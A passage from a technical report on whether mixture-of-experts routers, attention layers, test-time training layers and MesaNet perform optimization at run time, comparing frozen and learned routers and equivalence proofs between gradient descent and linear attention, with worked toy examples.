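| Frozen | 24.59 | 22.69 | 10.60 | 9.81 |
| Redrawn at every step | 26.43 | 26.88 | 11.69 | 11.75 |

The frozen router beat the learned one in three of the four columns. These differences are too small to interpret because Fan and colleagues could run each setting only once, but redrawing the router worsened results by much more. On OpenWebText, a dense network with as many active parameters as the MoE models scored 24.39, and one with as many total parameters scored 22.70. Token-level routing with a frozen router thus matched the larger dense network, which runs all its parameters on every token. The redrawn router did worse than even the plain 124-million-parameter network, at 26.20, so the extra experts made results worse on this text.

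Partitioning by language, though more sensible, didn't help. Fan and colleagues trained one model to send each of the four languages in the Wikipedia text to its own expert throughout the network. It scored 11.72, compared with 11.61 for a learned router that chose once, in the first layer, for all layers, and 10.60 for frozen routers that chose separately in each layer. Roller and colleagues had a similar result with five MoE layers, where perplexity was 23.21 when each layer had its own table and 23.74 when all five shared one. Using different partitions across layers, even arbitrary ones, gives the network more combinations of experts to work with.

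### Why a stable partition could be enough

Suppose a network has to memorize eight unrelated facts, and each of its two experts has room for four. A fixed table sends questions about facts 1 to 4 to expert 1 and the rest to expert 2. Each expert learns its four facts, and the network answers every question correctly. Any other even split would have worked as well, so a learned router could not improve on the table.

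Redrawing the table at every step sends each expert questions about all eight facts. Each expert can store only four, so it answers half of the questions correctly. Splitting by position has the same effect, because a question about any fact can appear anywhere in a text. A single expert would also answer half correctly, so adding the second doesn't improve accuracy.

The main pattern in the experiments is that arbitrary partitions did about as well as learned ones when they were stable and depended on the text. The two routers that failed each lacked one of these properties. Fan's redrawn router responded to content, sending similar vectors to the same experts within each step of about a million tokens, but its partition did not last. Roller's table by position was stable but did not depend on content. The likely explanation is that most of the benefit of an MoE layer comes from experts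 adapting to whatever a stable partition sends them.

In the example, the table was complete before either expert knew anything, yet every question reaches the expert that knows the answer. Somebody who examined only the finished network might wrongly conclude that the router picks the most knowledgeable expert. A frozen router likewise evaluates no objective on the current input, and its matrix was never fitted to one. If it performs almost as well as a learned router, the good performance of an MoE model is not evidence that its router optimizes anything at run time.

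The example leaves out structure in the data. If some of the facts followed a common rule, a split that kept them together would store the rule once instead of twice, and a router could benefit from learning that split. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) gives a proof for an idealized case of this kind, in which the experts specialize first and the router then learns by gradient descent to send each cluster of data to suitable experts. Experiments are therefore still needed to measure how much a learned router helps on real text.

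### Learning around a frozen router

A router with frozen weights can still change its choices during training, because its inputs change. In the toy MoE layer from the beginning of this report, the vector (1, 2) for "bank" in the river sentence went to experts 1 and 3. Suppose that expert 2 would do better and that the router's matrix is frozen. Gradient descent can still adjust the embeddings and the earlier layers until the first entry of the vector falls below 0.5, at which point expert 2 replaces expert 3. Fan and colleagues point out this possibility. Their experiment shows that the router's matrix need not be trained, which is a weaker result than showing that routing need not be learned. A table that assigns experts by token ID rules out this kind of learning, because training cannot change a token's ID.

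In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) removed the router matrix from an otherwise standard MoE layer, leaving the earlier layers to learn the routing. With eight experts, the layer uses the last eight entries of the token's vector as the experts' scores. If the two highest scores are 1.5 for expert 2 and 0.9 for expert 4, the layer runs those two experts with gate weights of 0.65 and 0.35.

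The main comparison used a GPT-2-sized network with eight experts per layer, two of them active, and about 521 million parameters in total. Mohamud and colleagues tested a learned router, Self-Routing, a frozen random matrix and, as a lower bound, random scores redrawn in every forward pass. WikiText and LAMBADA test text prediction, HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

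| Router | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | HellaSwag accuracy | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 33.6 | 31.6 | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| Learned | 26.7 | 19.3 | 38.5% | 65.6% |
| Frozen random matrix | 27.0 | 20.1 | 38.9% | 65.9% |
| Self-Routing | 27.4 | 18.9 | 39.0% | 67.4% |
| Fresh random scores | 34.6 | 35.0 | 32.8% | 59.6% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of experts, because the dense network does only half as much feed-forward computation per token as the MoE models. The other four models differ only in their routing. Three of them have similar results, while the one with random scores again loses the whole benefit of experts. In three further training runs of each with different random seeds, the validation loss averaged 2.711 for the learned router and 2.712 for Self-Routing.

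After training, the eight routing entries separated the tokens by expert more clearly than other entries of the same vectors. The network had evidently learned to store routing information in them. It learned this equally well when Mohamud and colleagues picked the entries at random before training. Self-Routing shows that a separate router is unnecessary, but the choice of experts is still learned through gradient descent.

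Self-Routing's tie with the learned router also depends on the training recipe. Mohamud and colleagues switched off the load-balancing loss in their main runs. When they added it in a network with 692 million total parameters, the learned router's validation loss fell from 2.842 to 2.821, while Self-Routing's fell only from 2.838 to 2.833. With expert-choice routing, the losses were 2.818 for the learned router and 2.835 for Self-Routing. The learned router's lead with the balancing loss is about 1% in perplexity. It comes from single runs, but the gap in loss is more than three times the standard deviation they measured across seeds for Self-Routing in a similar network. Designers nearly always balance the experts in some way, so this comparison is fairer, and it suggests that a learned router has a small real advantage.

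The largest model, with 2.01 billion parameters in total, had a loss of 2.782 with a learned router and 2.785 with Self-Routing, both without balancing. In image classification, Self-Routing scored 79.7%, the learned router 79.5% and a dense network 79.8%, so the experts added no accuracy that the choice of router could have affected.

### When experts are very small

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports 62 experiments on small language models, most with 76 to 84 million parameters. "Equifinality" means reaching the same end by different paths. The main model has 1,024 single-neuron experts in each of eight layers. The router reduces a token's vector to 64 numbers, compares the direction of this shorter vector with that of a learned vector for each expert, and picks the experts with the closest match.

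The first experiment varied the path a token takes through a layer's experts, which the paper calls routing topology. In one version, the router picks 12 experts at once. In another, it picks four experts in each of three rounds, and their output is added to the token's vector before the router scores all the experts again. The scores in later rounds therefore depend on what the earlier experts contributed, a form of feedback within the layer that an ordinary router lacks.

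The feedback did not improve perplexity, which averaged 34.22 with one round and 34.65 with three over three seeds. Three further variants fell in the same range. In an equivalence test, all ten pairs of variants passed at a margin of about one point of perplexity, but only five passed at about 0.6. Ternovtsii and Bilak attributed the result to the direction of the updates. The second round's update to a token's vector pointed largely the same way as the first's, with a cosine of 0.805, so the extra rounds mostly amplified the first choice and did little to correct it. A single round with a learned scaling factor performed equally well.

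All five variants use a learned router. The comparison with routers that don't learn gave a different result:

| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router, learned | 32.76 |
| Cosine router, learned (best run) | 33.93 |
| Dense network with the same computation per token | 34.49 |
| Cosine router with random, frozen expert vectors | 35.03 |
| Fixed assignment by position | 36.04 |

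Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this as a graceful decline, since the fixed routers lose only one or two points against the best cosine router. But both fixed routers did worse than the dense network, which has no experts, so in this setting the whole benefit of the MoE layer depended on a learned router. Router size also mattered. The linear router has 5.3 times as many parameters as the cosine router, and enlarging the cosine router to match brought it to 33.14.

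The gap of about half a point between the frozen router and the dense network comes from one run of each, and perplexity varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.25. Even so, the result differs greatly from those of Fan and of Mohamud, whose frozen routers kept almost all of the benefit. The size of the experts may explain the difference. Those studies used four or eight experts, each a complete feed-forward block that can adapt to almost any mixture of tokens. A single neuron has little room to adapt, so which tokens it receives may matter much more. None of the three studies tested this by varying expert size under a frozen router.

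The narrow range among the cosine variants is also less surprising given that the dense network's perplexity of 34.49 lies inside it. If routing adds very little, different ways of routing can't differ by much. To address the possible objection that their experts were too weak to matter, Ternovtsii and Bilak set the experts' outputs to zero, which raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5. But this measures how much a finished network relies on a part it was trained with. A network trained from the start with 12 ordinary neurons in place of the experts did almost as well as the MoE model.

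Perplexity is a coarse measure of routing quality because it averages over all tokens, and most of them may be easy to predict whichever expert runs. Of the three cosine variants that Ternovtsii and Bilak tested on question answering, the one-round version had the best perplexity but scored worst on two of the three tests. However, these small models scored near chance, so the tests could hardly reveal an advantage of better routing either.

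### Telling the router which expert to use

The opposite intervention is to dictate the right choices during training. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, did this with sentences generated from templates. A template such as "X is in Y" and a list of pairs such as Paris and France together form one task. They proved that a one-layer transformer can route every sentence to an expert dedicated to its task, using only the words of the template, and predict valid next words with as little error as desired. An expert needs at most

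L × T + N

neurons, where L is the maximum length of a template, T the number of templates for the task and N a limit on the number of pairs. With five templates of up to ten words and about 200 pairs, that is roughly 250 neurons. The theorem says that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

To see what training does find, Nandakumar and colleagues built up to 40 tasks from a public database of facts and trained a one-layer model with vectors of only 30 entries. They compared three objectives: the prediction loss alone, the prediction loss with a load-balancing loss, and the prediction loss with a task-routing loss,

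−(1/N) Σ log pₓ

in which N now stands for the number of tokens in the batch and pₓ for the probability that the router gives to the expert designated for token x's task. It has the same form as the prediction loss, with the designated expert in place of the next token.

With 20 tasks and seven experts, the prediction loss, alone or with load balancing, sent each task's tokens to many experts. The task-routing loss sent most tokens of each task to a single expert. Accuracy, the share of generated sentences that exactly matched one in the data, was 89.6% with the prediction loss alone, 90.1% with load balancing and 91.2% with task routing. Across the 16 combinations of task and expert counts with more than one expert, task routing beat the prediction loss alone in 14, by about one percentage point on average.

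This task hardly required multiple experts, since models with a single expert already reached between 86.3% and 88.8%. The trained model's feed-forward width was only 10, far less than the theorem allows for, so the experiment doesn't test the construction in the proof. It does show that greater specialization need not improve accuracy, because the diffuse and specialized routers scored nearly the same.

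It also shows one way clear specialization can arise without any evaluation of the experts. The experimenters' labels determined the designated expert for each task, and the task-routing loss doesn't contain any expert's output. At run time, the router classifies the sentence without the labels, using rules it learned from them. Clear specialization in a released model therefore doesn't prove that its router compares experts.

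### Larger models

The best evidence that learned routing helps comes from Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, a much larger study from DeepMind. They trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. The models had 2 to 512 experts per MoE layer and up to 200 billion parameters in total. They compared three routers. The first, a variant of BASE, used learned scores with a Sinkhorn step to balance the load. The second divided the token's ID by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick one. The third was trained by reinforcement learning. It sampled an expert, and training made that choice more likely if the network then predicted the next token better than expected.

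The balanced learned router performed best at every model size, followed by reinforcement learning and then hashing, and all three beat dense networks. Reinforcement learning came second even though it rewards the choice of expert for its actual result, which the usual gradient does not. Clark and colleagues note that its gradient is very noisy. In small models, it came close to the balanced learned router.

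They summarized the results in a formula for the loss L of a model with N active parameters and E experts. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large E, it is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

Adding experts lowers the loss because b is negative, but c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows. The fitted c was 0.009 for the balanced router and 0.012 for both reinforcement learning and hashing. Extrapolating the formula suggests that experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters with the balanced router, 85 billion with reinforcement learning and 83 billion with hashing. These sizes are far larger than the models used for the fit, and Clark and colleagues expect the thresholds to rise with more training data. The exact thresholds are therefore less certain than the finding that the benefit shrinks more slowly with the balanced router, which suggests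 that the choice of router matters.

The design of the hash may explain part of the gap between this result and that of Roller and colleagues. Clark and colleagues describe a hash that takes a remainder, which appears to give every layer the same partition because all their MoE layers had the same number of experts. Roller and colleagues found that sharing one table between layers hurt performance. Clark and colleagues also did not test a frozen router whose inputs can adapt, the version that did well in the small studies. DeepSeek-V4, which is far larger than any of these models, still has learned routers in all but its first three MoE layers.

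Clark and colleagues warn that results from a single model size cannot be extrapolated. This warning applies to the frozen matrices, which Fan, Mohamud and Ternovtsii tested only in networks with fewer than 700 million total parameters.

Some evidence from a related mechanism points in the other direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak cite a 2026 study of sparse attention, in which a gate selects the tokens that a head may attend to. Learned gates beat frozen random ones by about 2% in perplexity in a model with 31 million parameters, but the two were equal at 1.7 billion. The proposed explanation is that the rest of the network has so many more parameters than the gates that it adapts to any selection they impose. They also cite a method that copies the routes of a trained MoE model into a frozen router for a new model. The new model learns faster than it would with a router trained alongside it.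 Its partition is stable from the start, but was produced by an earlier round of gradient descent rather than chosen arbitrarily.

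## Experiments on layers that contain an optimizer

Neither learned routers nor frozen random ones compute a gradient when a user's text arrives, but some attention layers may. This idea came from research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a model will often continue with "maison". Its weights stay the same, so the forward pass must have made some use of the examples. Gradient descent uses examples to improve predictions during training, so researchers asked whether a forward pass could run gradient descent too.

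### One attention layer as one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single layer of linear attention, the kind without a softmax, can carry out one gradient step exactly. Its weights are the raw dot products, so its output for a query q is Σ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ.

Suppose that a prompt consists of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each stored in one token, followed by a new input x whose y is missing. One way to predict the missing y is to fit the model y = Wx to the pairs by lowering the squared error

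L(W) = ½ Σ (W xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the x's and y's are single numbers, a gradient step of size η changes W by

ΔW = η Σ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) xᵢ

and so changes the prediction for the new input by

ΔW x = η Σ (xᵢ · x) (yᵢ − W xᵢ)

The last line is linear attention, and it also holds for vectors. The query is the new input, the keys are the example inputs, and the values are the current W's errors on the examples. In the layer, W_Q and W_K copy the x part of each token, W_V computes the error, and one more matrix multiplies the sum by η.

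In a small example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the errors are 2 and 4. The new input 3 has dot products of 3 and 6 with the example inputs, so the layer outputs 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3.0, while the true answer is 6. One step of gradient descent gives the same output as the layer, since ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.0 and 1.0 × 3 = 3.0. Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so η would be 0.2 in their formula.

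The first layer also updates the examples by subtracting ΔW xᵢ from each yᵢ. The tokens then hold the remaining errors, 1 and 2, so a second layer can take the next step.

| Layers | Errors on the two examples | Implied weight W | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.06, 0.13 | 1.94 | 5.81 |

The network never stores W, and the optimization's progress is visible only in the errors that remain in the tokens. This is semi-amortized optimization in Amos's sense, with each of the K layers performing one gradient step. The layers respond to the gradient of an objective that depends on the prompt, but they never compute the loss itself or compare values of W.

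### What trained layers learned

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task had its own hidden linear rule, ten examples with ten input numbers each, and one more input whose output the layer had to predict. No task was repeated, and the training loss measured only the error of that prediction.

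The trained layer predicted as well as one gradient step with the best possible step size. Because two different algorithms can give similar outputs, the experimenters also inspected the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss.

They then gave the layer larger inputs than those used in training. Its predictions quickly got worse, as did those of gradient descent with an unchanged step size. In the toy example, multiplying all the numbers by ten turns the pairs into (10, 20) and (20, 40). One step of size 0.1 then moves W from 0 to 100, so the prediction for 30 is 3,000 instead of 60. The layer optimizes at run time, but its step size was fitted to familiar inputs during training. Millidge expected direct optimizers to handle unfamiliar situations better than amortized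 ones, but a single learned step lacks that advantage.

Applying the layer repeatedly gave a similar result. With full-size updates, both the trained layer and gradient descent soon diverged, because training had tuned them for one step. With each update scaled down to 75%, the loss of both fell in the same way over repeated steps.

Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step, so that the error falls more evenly in all directions. The match was almost perfect for a five-layer network once each step of the variant had its own two settings, but it was weaker with softmax attention.

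In ordinary text, a question and its answer occupy different tokens, but the construction requires both in one token. A two-layer network trained on separate tokens reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two. The first layer had apparently learned to copy each answer into the token of its question, so only the second layer took a gradient step. The first layer could do this copying only with softmax attention. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that trained transformers can become mesa-optimizers, in Hubinger's term, but they expected their findings to explain only part of in-context learning in large models.

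### The objection from pretrained models

The regression networks trained only on prompts made of pairs, using the same kind of task they were later tested on. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Some weights can run gradient descent, but pretraining may not find them.

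They also found the constructed weights implausible. In a language model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B, W_Q and W_K would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are much denser. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only the product of W_Q and W_K matters, and two dense matrices can have a very sparse product, so this comparison is weaker than it looks.

A better argument is that a language model's output depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch ignores order because it adds up the errors on all the examples. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-classification data set in ten different orders, and also fine-tuned the model on them (continued its training with those examples). Order affected the model's output probabilities considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when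 they were used for fine-tuning, even with fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time.

They also compared the model's ten most probable next tokens after it read the examples with those after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also used examples much less efficiently. On the news task it reached an accuracy of 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning from only a few.

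These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading examples has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model on them. They are weaker evidence against a small inner model like the one in the regression networks. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned single value matrices as stand-ins for such a model, but said they could not search every subset of the weights and called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

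Theoretical work has strengthened the case for regression. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a proof for a single layer of linear attention. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examines whether training can find the required weights, and arrives at a form of gradient descent that scales its steps differently in different directions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to softmax attention and classification, but claims only that transformers "may" learn this way. None of these theorems covers models pretrained on ordinary text.

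### Fast weights and test-time training layers

Designers can also build the inner loop into a layer, so that nobody has to look for it afterwards. The oldest version uses fast weights, which change while the network reads, in contrast to the slow weights that training has fixed. As von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, explain, many recent alternatives to softmax attention keep a matrix Φ of fast weights and update it at every token:

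Φ ← γΦ + β v kᵀ

Here v kᵀ is the matrix of products of each entry of v with each entry of k, and the layer's output is Φq. The number γ is a forget gate and β is an input gate. The layer computes both from the current token, much as an LSTM does. Without the gates, the layer is again linear attention, with the sum over past tokens stored in a matrix.

The update is a gradient step on the objective −v · Φk, which decreases as Φk moves in the direction of v. Another family of layers, beginning with DeltaNet, uses the squared error ½|v − Φk|² instead. Its update adds β(v − Φk)kᵀ to Φ, so it depends on the current prediction Φk.

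The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show the difference between linear attention and DeltaNet when β is 0.1 and there is no forgetting. After both pairs, linear attention has a fast weight of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. DeltaNet also starts with 0.2, but this weight already predicts 0.4 for the input 2, so DeltaNet adds only 0.1 × (4 − 0.4) × 2 = 0.72, for a total of 0.92. If the prompt keeps repeating the pairs, the weight in linear attention grows by 1.0 each time without limit, while DeltaNet's approaches the correct value of 2 because only DeltaNet's updates depend on its prediction error.

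A test-time training layer, which Sun and colleagues introduced, replaces the matrix with a small network g that has its own fast weights W. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, describe the basic form. For each token vector x, the layer takes a gradient step on

|g(θ_K x; W) − θ_V x|²

and then outputs g(θ_Q x; W) with the updated W. The matrices θ_K, θ_V and θ_Q produce a key, a value and a query, as in attention. Ordinary training, the outer loop, sets them by backpropagation through the inner updates. The inner loop then adjusts W to the text at hand.

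Researchers call this objective key-value binding. They usually interpret the inner loop as memorizing which value belongs to which key, so that the query can later retrieve a value. If so, better memorization should help, or at least do no harm, and designers have therefore added deeper inner networks and more elaborate optimizers.

### Gradient ascent in the inner loop

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation on two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. They used LaCT in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a smaller model that generates new views of a scene from two photographs. They used ViTTT as an image classifier.

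Liu and colleagues first increased the number of inner gradient steps in trained models. The inner loss usually fell, as expected, but both the language model and the view generator got steadily worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch with training, because the outer loop had adapted the rest of the network to the original number of steps. Qwen3-30B-A3B similarly got worse when experimenters changed its number of active experts.

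A further reason is that the inner objective in LaCT and ViTTT, the negative dot product of prediction and value, has no minimum. With the two pairs from above and a plain linear layer, the inner loss is −10W, and each step of size 0.1 adds 1.0 to W. The prediction for 3 goes from 3 to 6, which happens to be correct, and then to 9 and 12, while the inner loss keeps falling. LaCT normalizes its weights after each update, so they can't grow like this, but a lower value of this objective still doesn't indicate a more accurate memory.

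Liu and colleagues then replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss at every step, and retrained each model from scratch. In another test, they used keys in place of queries. Higher values are better for both accuracy and PSNR, a measure of image fidelity.

| Inner loop | Language model, perplexity | New views, PSNR | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
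| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

All the differences are small, and several favour the altered version. Both changes should have badly harmed a system that stores and retrieves. Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained view generator and found that they occupied clearly different regions. The inner network therefore learns from one kind of input and then receives another, which is poorly suited to retrieval.

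The result with gradient ascent is less paradoxical than it sounds, because with a dot-product objective, ascent and descent differ only by a sign that training can compensate for. In the toy layer, ascent moves W from 0 to −1.0 instead of 1.0. But the values come from θ_V, which the outer loop trains. If training reverses the sign of θ_V, the values become −2 and −4, ascent moves W to 1.0, and the layer predicts 3.0 as before.

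The experiment shows that the inner objective designers wrote into LaCT and ViTTT does not explain why these layers work, and that the outer loop determines the role of the inner updates. It does not show that the inner objective has no effect in a trained layer. Reversing the sign in the toy layer without retraining would change the prediction from 3.0 to −3.0. The result also does not carry over directly to layers with a squared-error objective, because their update also contains the layer's own prediction, and ascent would amplify errors whatever the sign of the values.

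### The proof that these layers are linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer a different description of the inner loop. Their theorem applies to any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias, so that its output can be written as

f(x) = φ(x) W

where φ stands for all the earlier layers. Suppose that the network takes one gradient step on a loss L at the key k. By the chain rule, the step adds to W the products of φ(k) with the vector

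g = −η ∂L/∂f(k)

which is the direction in which the output at k should move. After a step for each token, the output for a query q is

φ′(q) W₀ + Σ (φ′(q) · φᵢ(kᵢ)) gᵢ

where φ′ is the current version of the earlier layers, and φᵢ is the version at the time of token i. This has the form of linear attention: φ′(q) acts as the query, φᵢ(kᵢ) as the keys and gᵢ as the values. Adding momentum to the inner optimizer only multiplies each gᵢ by a factor.

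In the toy layer, φ leaves its input unchanged and W₀ is 0. With the dot-product objective, gᵢ is 0.1 times the value, and the formula gives 3 × 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.0 without running the inner loop.

In other cases it disappears only from the notation. With a squared-error objective, gᵢ contains the inner network's error on token i, which depends on all earlier updates. If the inner loop also adjusts the earlier layers, φᵢ changes from token to token too. In ordinary linear attention, each key and value comes from its own token's vector, but here one has to run the inner loop to compute the "keys" and "values". Liu and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the result as a history-dependent mixing of queries, keys and values.

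They removed the additional components piece by piece, retraining the model each time, to see how much they contribute. The changes below are cumulative.

| Change | Language model, perplexity | New views, PSNR | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Update only the last inner layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| No weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 | 79.63% |
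| One linear inner layer | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| No separate step size per token | 16.12 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| No momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 | 79.39% |
| No orthogonalization (standard linear attention) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

The image classifier has no orthogonalization. Its last change removed a gradient normalization, and some of the earlier changes did not apply to it.

The full language model was 0.37 points of perplexity better than standard linear attention, and the full view generator was 0.21 decibels better, but the full image classifier was slightly worse. In all three tasks, the best version updated only the last inner layer. Removing weight normalization as well let the layers process all tokens in parallel instead of one after another, which made them up to four times as fast at run time. Viewing these layers as a kind of attention was therefore useful in practice.

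The last row shows the effect of removing orthogonalization, which LaCT borrows from a training optimizer called Muon. Orthogonalization changes an update matrix so that all its directions have equal strength. Removing it worsens the result by 0.83 points, more than the gap between the original language model and linear attention. It is also the component that fits the proof least well, because the derivation for LaCT replaces the orthogonalized sum of several tokens' updates with a sum of separately orthogonalized ones, and these are not equal in general. The small advantage of the full language model thus seems to come from an operation that linear attention does not contain. That alone doesn't show that the advantage comes from optimizing, since the operation may simply keep the updates on a useful scale.

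In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present evidence for a larger advantage. They started with an image classifier that used softmax attention and had an accuracy of 72.05%. They replaced its attention with layers that need less computation and kept all the other trained weights. When they froze the old weights and trained only the new ones, accuracy was 3.71% with linear attention and 67.33% with a test-time training layer that had a non-linear inner network.

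The plain linear layer had no new weights to train, so most of that gap is not a fair measure of the inner loop. With new weights, it reached 24.39%. After fine-tuning of the whole network, this version scored 66.23% and the test-time training layer scored 69.25%. A gap of three points remains, and accuracy rose with the depth of the inner network. Li and colleagues attribute this to non-linearity, because softmax attention resembles a two-layer network built from the keys and values. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which sets no limit on how non-linear φ can be, and it shows that "linear attention" in the theorem's broad sense can do considerably more than the standard kind.

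### An inner loop with the real loss

Liu and colleagues limit their claim to key-value binding. They exclude the design by Tandon and colleagues, whose inner loop lowers the next-token loss itself. A model in use can compute this loss for the text in its prompt, where every token but the first is the correct answer to a prediction. The model takes a gradient step

W ← W − η ∇ℓ(W)

where ℓ is the average loss on the last thousand or so tokens, and continues reading with the new weights. The loss on a token always comes from weights that have not yet seen it.

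The design is otherwise a transformer whose attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. The inner loop changes feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward block that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The outer loop minimizes the loss after the inner updates rather than the loss of the starting weights. This requires gradients of gradients.

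Run-time optimization needs starting weights that were trained for it. In a small demonstration, Tandon and colleagues removed attention from a network, so that it could predict a token only from the one before it. Inner updates hardly improved its predictions when they began from conventionally trained weights, but when the starting weights had been trained for such updates, the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

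Tandon and colleagues also changed a key-value binding model into their own design step by step, using 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens. They treat a difference of 0.001 in loss as insignificant.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 2.827 |
| Key-value binding | 2.818 |
| Key-value binding, with keys in place of queries | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss in the inner loop | 2.806 |
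| Final design | 2.805 |

The third row is consistent with Liu's finding that queries hardly matter in such layers. The largest gain came from replacing the inner objective with the final objective. The same architecture without inner updates had a loss of 2.825, so the updates account for nearly all of the improvement over attention alone.

In models with three billion parameters, the design had a lower loss than full attention at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it was 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at recalling details. Full attention found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens 99% of the time, while the new design found it 6% of the time. The inner loop compresses the text into a limited number of weights, and storing a random pass key does little to improve the prediction of later tokens until somebody asks for it.

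### Solving the inner problem

LaCT takes a few gradient steps towards no particular end point. MesaNet, by contrast, solves its inner problem almost completely at every token. It looks for the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ |vᵢ − Φ kᵢ|² + a penalty on large entries of Φ

over all the tokens so far, with less weight on tokens that a forget gate has faded out. The problem has exactly one solution. Let G be the sum of the products vᵢ kᵢᵀ, H the sum of the products kᵢ kᵢᵀ, and Λ the strength of the penalty. The output for a query q is then

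G q*, where q* solves (H + Λ) q* = q

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), G is 10 and H is 5. With a penalty of 0.1, q* is 3 / 5.1 = 0.588 and the output is 5.88, compared with 3.0 after one gradient step. The output is slightly below 6 because of the penalty.

Real keys have many entries, so the layer finds q* iteratively, with the conjugate gradient method. With zero iterations, q* equals q and the layer is ordinary gated linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters with 30 iterations per token. The largest had a perplexity of 11.49 on Wikipedia text, against 11.77 for gated linear attention and 11.58 for the best competing model with fast weights. On tests of recalling facts from the prompt, it scored 41.8, against 39.6 for gated linear attention and 52.3 for a standard transformer. The solver helps a little, but on recall it does not make up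 for lacking softmax attention's access to every earlier token.

The number of iterations can change after training. The model had trained with 30, and using fewer made predictions worse, especially late in a text, where some heads face harder systems of equations. But when the solver could stop as soon as its error was small enough, it needed only about 9 iterations on average, and the predictions were as good as before. Prediction quality evidently depends on how closely the solver approaches the solution, rather than on matching the number of iterations used in training.

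MesaNet thus meets more of the four conditions for run-time optimization than LaCT does. The current text defines its objective, and additional iterations help until the solver has converged. It still does not meet Hubinger's definition, because it refines a single solution instead of comparing candidates. The paper relates the layer to mesa-optimization. However, people supplied the solver, and the paper notes that training discovers only the inner objectives, through the matrices that produce keys and values.

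### What an equivalence proof settles

von Oswald and colleagues used the link between linear attention and gradient descent in 2022 to argue that attention can optimize. Liu and colleagues used much the same link in 2026 to argue that a layer designed to optimize is only attention. Both proofs can be correct, because an equivalence has no direction. It says that two formulas give the same output, and the toy layer outputs 3.0 whether one calls the calculation a gradient step or a weighted sum.

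If a layer reduces to a fixed weighted sum, engineers can drop the inner loop and compute the sum directly. The equivalence also shows that having an optimizer in a layer's code does not necessarily give the layer special capabilities. A single dot-product step from a fixed starting point is a closed formula, like the softmax, whose weights also solve an optimization problem without any search.

Rewriting a layer as attention cannot show that no optimization takes place. MesaNet, for example, writes its layer as linear attention with the query q* in place of q. The formula is correct, but computing q* still means solving a new system of equations for every token. The optimization is now part of the definition of q*, as it was part of the definition of gᵢ in Liu's theorem.

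Describing a layer as an optimizer implies that progress on its objective should improve its output, which experiments can test. In LaCT, more steps lowered the inner loss but made predictions worse. In MesaNet, progress on the inner objective improved the output until the solver converged. Tandon and colleagues used the prediction loss itself as the inner objective, and replacing key-value binding with it lowered the loss on new tokens.

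### Look-ahead in a chess network

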